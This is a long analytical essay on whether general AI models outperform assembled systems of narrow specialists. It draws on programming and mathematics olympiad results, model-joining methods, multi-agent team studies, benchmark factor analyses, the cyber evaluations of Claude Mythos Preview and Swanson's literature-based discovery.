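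The o1-ioi model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, along with test inputs. The system ran every program on the inputs and grouped the programs with matching outputs. It then chose up to 50 programs to submit, using a scoring formula that OpenAI had tuned on earlier contests. By contrast, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write.

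Under the contest's rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. On the same six problems, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal mark of about 360. o1-ioi would have scored 362.14 with 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. It had therefore often written a good program but failed to select it for submission.

On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807 and the full strategy raised it to 2214, a total gain of 541 points. o3 reached 2724 without the strategy, another 510 points higher. Specialising therefore helped a great deal within one generation of models, but the next generation scored higher without it.

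This comparison was between two general models, since o1-ioi is a general model with additional training rather than a narrow system. The result mainly concerns whether people or reinforcement learning should devise the problem-solving strategy. For example, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and use it to check its faster one. OpenAI also tested o3 after the contest and had given it more training and newer data, so the difference in results has several possible causes. o3 could also run its own code, so the winner was a general model with a narrow tool.

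Hand-made strategies still help models that have not learned equally good ones. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, write 5,000 programs for each part of the 2025 problems. Submitting a random selection scored 300.10 points. A strategy that grouped the programs by their outputs and had the model judge a tournament between the groups scored 446.75, enough for gold. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, a rule much like the one that worked for o3, scored only 277.36.

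Mathematics has followed a similar course. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into a formal language, and some proofs took up to three days. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. It worked from the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model.

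The two years had different problems, and Google had given Gemini extra mathematical practice and some hints. The specialised systems also contained language models, so again neither side was purely narrow. According to Doroshenko, by April 2026 another general model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, had scored 86% on a set of hard competition problems from 2025. Those problems require an answer rather than a proof, so they are easier to mark but allow a weaker comparison with AlphaProof.

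Programs and proofs are texts, and developers train general models heavily on both because customers want models that can write them. Few customers need a language model to play grandmaster chess. This would explain why general models have caught up with specialists in some fields and not others, without assuming a fixed limit on breadth. None of the comparisons tests the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that a specialist wins when both systems have the same training budget, because the budgets differed in every one.

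### Two models joined by their activations

The fairest rival to a single model is an assembled system with a wide interface. Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, built one by joining two Google language models without changing the weights of either. In their method, called CALM, both models read the same text, and every fourth layer of the smaller model sends its activations to the larger one. A learned matrix W converts the activations to the right size. A learned attention layer then selects what is relevant to the larger model's own computation and adds it:

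H_new = H_B + attention(H_B, W·H_A)

where H_A and H_B are the activations of the smaller and larger models. Training adjusts only W and the attention layer.

In the clearest experiment, the smaller model had memorised 25,000 pairs of letter strings and numbers, and the larger one could do arithmetic. The test was arithmetic on the strings, such as adding two and subtracting a third. The smaller model scored 0.7%, the larger one 0.0% and the joined pair 84.3%. The examples used to train the connection covered only 20% of the strings, so the connection must have learned how to look up a value.

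Neither model could do the task alone, but the task does not need such a wide interface. The smaller model correctly wrote out the expression with numbers in place of strings 98.1% of the time, and the larger model solved such expressions 73.7% of the time. Passing text from one to the other should therefore succeed about 72% of the time, and replacing the larger model with a calculator should raise this to about 98%. The joined pair probably did better than 72% because training the connection also gave it practice at the combined task.

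Bansal and colleagues also compared the joined pair with a single model, which they made by training the larger model further on the specialist's data:

| Task | Smaller specialist | Larger model | Joined pair | Larger model, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English from ten low-resource languages (score out of 100) | 37.2 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 48.2 |
| School mathematics in ten low-resource languages | 5.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
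| Completing programs (HumanEval) | 19.5% | 16.4% | 22.5% | 24.3% |
| Writing programs from descriptions (MBPP) | 28.0% | 28.6% | 32.2% | 43.0% |

The single model did better at translation and programming, the skills it had been trained on, but it got worse at some of its old ones. In school mathematics in widely spoken languages, it averaged 27.1%, against 33.1% for the joined pair, and the single model trained on code became worse at explaining code in words. The joined pair avoided these losses because its original weights stayed fixed. It also took less training, as the connection needed only about 5–7% of the specialist's data.

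When Bansal and colleagues replaced the specialist with an untrained network, the pair still scored 20.1% on HumanEval, compared with 16.4% for the larger model alone and 22.5% with the real specialist. More than half of the improvement therefore came from training the connection rather than from the specialist. Neither network was narrow, since even the specialist was a general language model with extra training in one area. Because a single computation runs through both networks, the pair could just as well count as one model.

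### Language models that direct or build narrow programs

In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, a language model worked with narrow tools. Copies of the model, each with its own prompt, took the roles of a principal investigator, an immunologist, a computational biologist and others. They held text meetings, with some guidance from a human researcher, to plan the design of nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. They chose three existing programs: ESM to suggest mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer to predict how the nanobody and the viral protein fit together, and Rosetta to estimate how tightly they bind. In laboratory tests, two of the project's 92 designs bound better to a recent variant and still bound strongly to the original virus.

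The language model could not have predicted those structures by itself, and none of the three programs could have chosen the other two. The agents' plan became a set of scripts that ran the tools in a fixed order and could be rerun for another nanobody without further planning. The project therefore needed broad knowledge to design the procedure and mostly narrow systems to carry it out. A biologist could have chosen the same tools, so the case is evidence that a general model can choose and combine narrow systems, but not that only a general model can.

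*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) takes this division of labour further. It gives each language model one hour to write a program that then plays StarCraft, a strategy game, without the model's help. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs that people had written. The general model had built a new narrow system very quickly, but the system was weak. This complicates the new-skill test, because if general models become good at building narrow systems, how easily a narrow system can be built will no longer count against the general model.

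### Choosing among specialists

An assembled system gains from specialists only if they outperform a generalist in their fields and the system can identify when to use them. Marjanović, Xu and colleagues tested both conditions in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) by giving 23 language models hard science questions to answer without tools.

The ordinary Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights did better in every field than a physics specialist and a chemistry specialist that other developers had made from the same base. Its lead was especially clear in physics and chemistry. The questions that only a specialist could answer were spread almost evenly across subjects, so training in chemistry had not given a distinct advantage in chemistry. A comparison with specialists and generalists of other designs gave similar results.

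This is evidence against assuming a model has the strengths its label suggests, but weaker evidence against specialists in general. These models were small, and the physics specialist's developer built it as an assistant for cosmologists, which may be poor preparation for exam problems. Both models are also fine-tuned language models, so their failure has no bearing on programs such as AlphaFold.

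Marjanović and colleagues formed pools of models and tested three ways of selecting an answer: a router that sent each question to one model, a vote for the most common answer, and another language model that judged the answers. With perfect selection, larger pools would always have done better, because they would have contained more correct answers. In practice, larger pools usually did worse than their best member. Pools drawn from one family of models did best, and a few of them beat their best member.

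The best single model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, averaged 29.4%. Taking a vote among five of its answers raised this to 32.2%, and having a judge choose among the five raised it to 36.5%. Extra attempts by one good model helped, but adding different models usually lowered the score, probably because accurate models tended to solve the same questions and the weaker ones mostly added wrong answers. The theoretical case for specialists assumed that a router would always find the right specialist, which was far from true here.

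However, these pools did not combine skills, because every method ended by selecting one model's answer. A pool could not combine one model's insight about physics with another's insight about chemistry.

### Teams on different kinds of task

Agents that exchange messages can divide a task among themselves. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. In some teams, the agents worked independently. Other teams had a coordinator, discussion between agents, or both. The table shows changes as percentages of the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as 81%.

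| Type of task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because they can study different sources at the same time and a coordinator can combine their reports. But in the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, but the messages about them used part of the budget.

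Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent scores above about 45%. Their table of results supports this only in part. Single agents scored between 31% and 35% on financial analysis, web research and command-line tasks, yet the best team's gain ranged from 2% to 81%. On office work, the single agent scored well above 45%, and the best team still did slightly better. Whether a task divides into parallel parts seems to matter more than the single agent's score. The full statistical model, which includes many other factors, accounts for 37% of the variation in performance on configurations it was not fitted to, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases.

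Other experiments show how much the answer depends on the task and on how resource use is counted. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on college computer science started at 56.86% with one agent and declined as copies of the same model were added, while accuracy on factual questions fluctuated with no clear trend. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that none of the tasks behind the 45% rule involve interacting with a user. It also notes that input tokens make up most of the cost. If four agents each read the same 50,000-token file, the team uses 200,000 input tokens. Equalising the number of steps will therefore favour the team, while equalising tokens will favour the single agent.

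The members of these teams were general models with access to the same tools, so the experiments measure how organising such models into a team helps or harms performance. They don't show what a team of narrow systems could do. The results are still relevant to the growth test, because we would expect heavy losses on sequential planning, as seen here, if every handover loses something. But Kim and colleagues did not vary the number of skills in a task, so they did not run the test itself.

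### What limits a team

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a mathematical model of when a team gains more from its members' different skills than it loses in coordinating them. Competence measures how well the members do the work, and coordination measures how well output holds up as the team grows. In their worked example, a team of m members with competence L and average coordination ability c produces, per member,

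F/m = L · e^(1.75m/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(c−1)

The exponential factor represents the gains from dividing the work, which level off. When c is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the team grows, because each member has to keep track of more colleagues. Output per member is highest at

m* = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

The best size is 6 at c = 0.75 and 34 at c = 0.95. At c = 1 or above, output per member keeps rising with size, so there is no best size. Making members more competent raises output but does not change the best size.

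Competence depends on the team's average skills, a and b, in two kinds of work:

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A low score on either task pulls this average down sharply. A programmer who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, which gives L = 5. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. Suppose a general model scores 4 at both tasks. It beats either specialist working alone, but a team of its copies loses to the mixed team if both teams coordinate equally well. If the model scored above 5 at both tasks, its copies would win.

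According to Imas and colleagues, human teams are limited because people have finite attention and memory, lose detail when they summarise work for each other, and have private goals. Copies of one model could escape these limits, since they share weights and an objective and can pass on their complete working state. But the copies also share the same weaknesses, so adding more of them does not create a mosaic of complementary skills. Specialists do have complementary skills, but they need an interface to share their work.

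The formula illustrates this trade-off but doesn't measure it, and Imas and colleagues describe it as somewhat ad hoc. Averaging skill scores also assumes that the skills combine without difficulty, but a writer can document a program only if she understands enough of it. Imas and colleagues consider current AI agents poor at coordinating, and cite an interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. OpenAI's researchers found that agents trained together readily settle into working independently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents among four possible routes to superintelligence, and better coordination would matter a great deal to that route.

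### What each interface loses

Text can express almost anything, but the sender has to decide what to include. In Kim and colleagues' agent teams, each agent compressed a long history of reading and tool use into a short message, and the recipient could not recover what the message left out. Structured data, such as a file of atomic coordinates, preserves exact quantities but omits anything the format has no field for. AlphaFold-Multimer can pass a predicted structure to Rosetta with very little loss, but the file has no field for an immunologist's doubts about the target.

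Activations can hold much more information than text. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a message of 100 tokens carries at most about 1,560 bits. If one layer of a network represents each token with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, its activations for a single token can hold up to 65,536 bits, about 42 times as much as the whole message.

A receiving network has to learn to use this capacity, which the available results suggest is difficult. CALM's gains on practical tasks were modest, Queen scored 290 points lower than the network it reads, and general models often did better when they wrote down a picture's contents in one call and answered in a second than when they answered in a single call. A trained connection also works only between the networks it was trained for, whereas any two language models can exchange English. People can also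 read a text message and notice a mistake in it, which is hard to do with activations.

### When the joining part is a general model

The assembled systems differ in what does the joining:

| System | Components | What passes between them | What joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | Many attempts by one language model | Programs and test results | A procedure that people designed |
| Queen | A chess network and a language model | The network's representation of the board | The language model |
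| CALM | Two language models | Activations | Learned layers |
| Virtual Lab | Copies of a language model and three protein programs | Text, scripts and data files | The language model during planning, scripts afterwards |
| Marjanović and colleagues' pools | Up to 23 language models | Finished answers | A router, a vote or a language model as judge |
| Kim and colleagues' coordinated teams | Several language-model agents | Text | A language model |

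People disagree about what systems like Queen and the Virtual Lab imply. Supporters of the collection view can count them as successes, because the exceptional performance comes from narrow programs. Without the Leela network, for example, Queen plays chess much worse. The language model does not have to be the best at anything. On this view, coordination is one more specialism, and engineers may eventually train a small system to do it.

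An opponent can count the same systems as evidence against the collection view. Choosing AlphaFold-Multimer for a project requires some knowledge of biology, software and the researcher's goal, which is broad for a supposed specialist. Without its language model, Queen would still contain a very strong chess player, but it could not explain its moves. If every assembled system that handles unfamiliar requests has a general model at its centre, then narrow systems alone are not enough to handle such requests.

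The assembled systems support the claim that one network does not need to contain every superhuman skill, since narrow tools can supply some of them, but they are not evidence that narrow systems can replace a general model, because they include one. The systems in the table that had no general model as coordinator did an easier job, since o1-ioi's procedure applied to one kind of contest and the Virtual Lab's scripts repeated an existing plan.

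An experiment could separate the two claims by keeping the tools the same and changing only the coordinator. One version would use a fixed script, another a small model trained only to assign work, and another a general model. All three would get requests nobody had planned for, such as a chess lesson for a child who speaks Hindi or a protein design with an unusual safety requirement. If the small coordinator matched the general model, that would be the best evidence so far for the collection view. If it kept failing even with more training, the coordinator would need broad knowledge, which no additional narrow tool could supply.

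## Whether frontier models gain skills together or one at a time

The general model that coordinates an assembled system may itself be a kind of collection. After pretraining, AI companies train a model on graded exercises, often with a separate set for each skill they want it to have. If each set improves only the skill it targets, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is close to being many narrow systems stored in one file.

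### Graded exercises for each skill

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that current training looks much like this. He describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that are scored automatically. One environment might teach a model to use a web browser and another to build financial models in Excel. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the progress on benchmarks to billions of dollars spent paying doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers for the skills the benchmarks test.

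Patel reasons that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, companies would not need to teach them so much in advance. He accepts that for browsers and other common tools, teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately, but says that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. For example, a biologist he met has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An engineer could train a classifier for that, but it would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and her next small task would need another classifier.

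Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar account in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new environments, and he suspected that these teams take ideas from the benchmarks they want to do well on. He compared a model to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practising for 10,000 hours. He thought a student who did well after only 100 hours would probably have a better career, because the first student had prepared so thoroughly for one thing.

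Pretraining fits this picture less well, because nobody selects its data skill by skill. Patel suggested to Sutskever that pretraining might still be the same process, with the 10,000 hours of practice already contained in the huge quantity of text. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data.

The companies' spending on targeted exercises doesn't show that skills fail to transfer. If general training brought a model to 70% on spreadsheet tasks and customers wanted 95%, a company would pay for spreadsheet exercises even though most of the skill had come from general training. Patel and Sutskever are describing how poorly present models generalise, and they don't claim that a machine's skills have to stay separate. Patel expects much more human-like learners within a decade or two.

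### Whether enough variety would produce general skill

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, agree that current reinforcement learning produces skills that generalise poorly, but attribute this to the small number of training environments. Before OpenAI's GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task. GPT-3 had learned from so much text that it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in a prompt. Barnett and his co-authors expect reinforcement learning across thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect.

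They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person nearly six years without a break at five minutes each. Using as much computing for reinforcement learning as companies use for pretraining would require roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks. They propose producing these tasks by giving a model the specification of an existing program and having it write one that behaves identically. A computer can check whether the two programs' behavior matches.

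A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. The system in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) trained on 200 simulated control tasks, many with different bodies, and adapted quickly to tasks it had not seen. But according to learning theory, the benefit depends on whether the training tasks reveal the features that the new task needs. Thousands of exercises in copying software could cover many kinds of programming and still teach a model nothing about negotiating a contract. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that such training would make a model competent at high-level management. They also have a commercial interest in the approach, since their company, Mechanize, builds reinforcement-learning environments.

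### How one factor comes out of a table of scores

People outside the AI companies can see models' benchmark scores but not their training data. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence was the cause. Researchers now study AI models in the same way, using benchmarks as the tests.

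Suppose three companies have each released a model with a different strength, and a fourth model is old and weak. The scores are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| B | 65 | 80 | 65 |
| C | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| D (old) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The average on every test is 60, so the four models' distances from it in mathematics are 20, 5, 5 and −30, and in coding 5, 20, 5 and −30. To find the correlation, one multiplies the paired distances, adds them up and divides by the sum of squares, which is the same for both tests:

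r = (20×5 + 5×20 + 5×5 + 30×30) / (20² + 5² + 5² + 30²) = 1,125/1,350 = 0.83

The other two pairs of tests give the same figure. The next step is to look for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, which is called the first principal component. When K tests all have the same positive correlation r, the best weights are equal, and the component's share of the variation is

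(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With three tests and r = 0.83, the component captures 89% of the variation. However, it reflects only D's weakness, because the three newer models, A, B and C, all have the same score on it. The 89% is therefore not strong evidence of a general ability. Without D, each correlation becomes −0.5 and the equal-weighted sum captures none of the variation, because A, B and C have identical totals.

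Factor analysis is a related method that first sets aside the variation in scores that is unique to each test. A factor's share of the remaining variation is therefore not directly comparable with a principal component's share of the total variation.

### What the real scores show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Benchmark correlations* that the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's score on a mathematics test thus predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one number, its Capabilities Index, because model rankings are similar across benchmarks.

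Several other analyses find one large factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the index, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a public leaderboard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also subtract the upward trend in scores over time.

| Analysis | Data | Share of the first factor or component | Share after removing the trend over time |
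|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half | Not reported |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | Not reported |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 versions of models, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of shared variation | 59.6% of shared variation |

The large shares and the high correlations are nearly the same finding. Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an average rank correlation of 0.79. From that average, the formula above gives a first component of 81%, close to the actual 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* adds that a single factor may mean that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, in which case the factor shows little about how broad the shared ability is.

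Epoch AI also found a second component, much smaller than the general factor and barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The general factor could reflect what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives all the scores, or a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

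Zhu tested whether one number could predict models' scores on benchmarks left out of its calculation. On four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage disappeared with a different prediction method, so any structure beyond the average is small.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) gives the collection view its best statistical support. It extracts eight factors, and the top models on seven of them were fairly small (7 to 13 billion weights), with training that closely matched the skill. But its method requires the factors to be uncorrelated, which can split one shared ability among several factors. Zhu avoids this by allowing factors to correlate, and notes that the number of factors found depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. The *ADELE technical blog*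 also attributes the conflicting results to changes in which models researchers test and to collections of benchmarks that are too small and too alike.

Krakauer, one of the critics who earlier compared capable machines to a collection of calculators, argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward. The second group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend.

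Krakauer also removes the general component and finds mostly negative correlations in what is left, which he interprets as underlying specialisation. Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because the component weights the five benchmarks almost equally. Each model's five remainders must therefore add up to about zero, so a high one forces others down. That alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, close to the −0.24 he reports. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics and hard science questions, are more informative.

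### Bigger models get more of everything

Developers generally give a larger model more of every kind of training, so its scores would rise together even if its skills had nothing in common. Suppose that each score is

score_j = √0.75 · S + √0.25 · u_j

where S is the overall scale of the model's training and u_j is a separate ability for benchmark j, with all of these independent and scaled to the same spread. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.75. With twelve benchmarks, the first component captures 77% of the variation, about what Zhu found, although the model learned each skill on its own.

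Kearns (2026) measured part of this effect in 4,395 open models, using 19 sets of difficult reasoning questions. The average correlation between sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of weights, so size explains some of the agreement but not most of it. The remaining correlation could come from shared ability or from differences in training, since two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of data.

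Kearns goes further and calls the general factor a proxy for size. When he included size in the analysis and rescaled the scores, two main factors, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation, replaced a dominant factor that had explained 72%. But rescaling alone gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the factor.

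Removing the trend over time has the opposite weakness. Zhu points out that newer models may really have improved in something that helps with every benchmark, and the adjustment would remove that improvement too. His estimate of the trend's effect is also very uncertain. Removing the trend lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7.

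An experiment could remove the confound by varying the training for each skill independently. Experimenters would prepare a set of exercises for each of six skills, then train 64 (2⁶) copies of one pretrained model, one for each possible combination of sets, including none. Unrelated text would replace the omitted exercises, so all the copies would have the same size and amount of training. Whether a copy had practised mathematics would then be unrelated to whether it had practised coding. If the skills shared nothing, their scores should be uncorrelated across the copies. A positive correlation would show that practice in one skill had helped with another, although the benefit might come from general habits such as checking an answer. The controlled transfer experiments are small, partial versions of this design.

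Training 64 copies of a frontier model would be extremely expensive, but Epoch AI suggests a cheaper test. Researchers could create a benchmark for an unusual skill and see whether models with high general scores do well on it. If no developer had trained a model on that skill, "more of every kind of training" could not directly explain a high score. But without access to the training data, outsiders can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model.

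### How uneven the models are

One general factor can coexist with large gaps between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, written in late August 2026 and published by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, extends the Capabilities Index to include human test-takers and rates each model and each group of people on four abilities instead of one. It places the best models above every human group on science questions. On one set of chemistry questions, specialists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, specialists scored 81% and the best model scored 95%.

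In the same analysis, the best models probably do better than average people but still worse than experts on abstract visual puzzles, which most people solve almost perfectly. On long practical tasks, the models had roughly reached the level of a skilled non-specialist. These placements are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs placed some of the human groups differently.

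A model's ability can also differ between tasks that seem similar. Sutskever describes a model that excels on hard programming tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one, then brings back the first when told about the second. A similar contrast appeared in computer security in 2026, between finding a weakness in a program and working out how an attacker could use it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend at using known weaknesses. The review could not establish how much better the model was than earlier ones at finding new weaknesses. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

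Uneven scores alone do not show that a model's skills are separate. A model with a single ability would also score 95% on one test and 20% on another if the second were harder for machines, though people might find the first harder. It is better evidence of separate skills when models rank differently from one test to the next, as when Claude leads on computer tasks but is weak in mathematics. But benchmark scores are highly correlated, so these changes in rank are limited.

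### Where Mythos Preview's security skill came from

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in these security skills, and they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the model gained an expert skill largely through transfer.

Millidge suspects that Anthropic trained the skill directly. He had seen no explicit statement of where it came from, and in his post about the model he calls this view highly speculative and says he has no inside information. He argues that security is almost ideal for reinforcement learning because there is plenty of freely available software to practise on and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic also already had suitable exercises, since it tests its models' security skills before release. He also cites the model's results, which improved hugely in security, substantially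 in software engineering and less in most other areas. In his experience, a sudden jump in one skill usually comes from exercises aimed at it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level security tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to finish a second simulation, but according to Epoch AI's review, a later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

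These tests show that the skill is real, but not how the model acquired it. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) comes from a comparison with earlier models over time. Comparing Mythos Preview with models of similar general ability would be more relevant. If security skill were a by-product of coding and reasoning, its security scores should be about as far ahead as its coding and reasoning scores. Direct training could put them much further ahead.

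Even an exceptional security score would not show whether a model gained that skill separately from others, because a small improvement at each step has a large effect on a long task, as with the chained mathematics problems. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 97%, for example, raises the chance of completing 20 independent steps from 12% to 54%. Exploiting a security weakness often takes many steps that build on earlier ones, so a generally more reliable model might improve sharply at it without any special practice.

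Millidge also predicts that other developers could use direct training to bring existing open models to a similar level within about a year. Their success would show that direct training is sufficient, but not that Anthropic used it. Better evidence would come from Anthropic's training records, or from a copy of the model trained without security-related exercises. Even the records might not settle the question, because ordinary coding exercises include finding and fixing faults, and pretraining text includes much about security. A company could truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained a skill that the model had practised in other forms.

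### The cost of the next skill

The general model does better on the new-skill test under either account of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic is right, the security skill required almost nothing beyond training the company was already doing. If Millidge is right, Anthropic had to pay for exercises, but the model's existing coding skill made them useful by producing the first successes to reward. A network trained only on security, from random weights, would not have had that advantage.

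As in the theoretical comparison, this advantage disappears if the narrow system can start from a copy of the same pretrained model. Millidge says that even small models can perform a chosen task at a high level if trained on the right exercises, and that the main obstacle is preparing those exercises, not model size. In that case, a company could make a separate security specialist for about the same additional cost.

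Patel disagrees with Barnett and colleagues about how the cost of adding a skill changes as a model learns more of them. The answer affects the break-even point given earlier, P/(b − a) new skills. Suppose pretraining costs P = 10,000 and each new narrow system costs b = 100. If every skill needs its own large set of exercises, and adding one to the general model always costs a = 80, the general model becomes cheaper after 500 skills. If earlier practice reduces a to 5, the break-even point falls to about 105.

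Researchers could test whether models gain skills together by training them on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total amount of training, and counting how many exercises each model then needs to reach a fixed score in an unfamiliar environment. Barnett and colleagues' argument implies that this count should fall steeply as the number of training environments grows, while the collection view implies that it should hardly change. AI companies' total spending on exercises can't answer the question, because it would rise in either case if they kept adding skills.

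## Discoveries that drew on several fields

A discovery that needs knowledge from two distant fields is better evidence that a model can combine its skills than benchmark scores are. A system that has read almost everything ought to be well placed to make one. In 2023, Patel told Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models had memorised nearly all human knowledge but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He said a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things caused the same symptom and see a possible cure.

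Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models already had enough knowledge, especially of biology, but not yet the skill to put the facts together. The economist Tyler Cowen returned to the question in *Dwarkesh’s Question* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). In 2023 he had joked that the models had made such discoveries and "we just haven't asked them", but by 2025 he was less sure. Patel had still not heard a good answer.

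### Knowledge that nobody had put together

The idea behind the challenge is older than language models. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains it as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields don't know about each other's work. If one literature links A to B and another links B to C, a reader of both can propose a link between A and C.

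Swanson's first example, from 1986, was about Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes. As *EpiphaNet* recounts, a few papers reported that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. Other papers, which did not mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

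Two years later Swanson described eleven indirect links between migraine and magnesium deficiency. In this case, as he later explained in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011), a 1973 article had already reported that injections of a magnesium compound stopped migraine attacks in ten patients. Only two articles cited it in the next 15 years. After Swanson drew attention to it and two other neglected reports, about 57 articles cited at least one of the three within a decade, and all but two of those also cited him.

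Swanson read two literatures and saw a link that specialists in each had missed, which supports the case for holding both in one model. But he was not a physician, and he began by comparing article titles. Very little knowledge of each field, passed along as text, was enough for him to propose the link.

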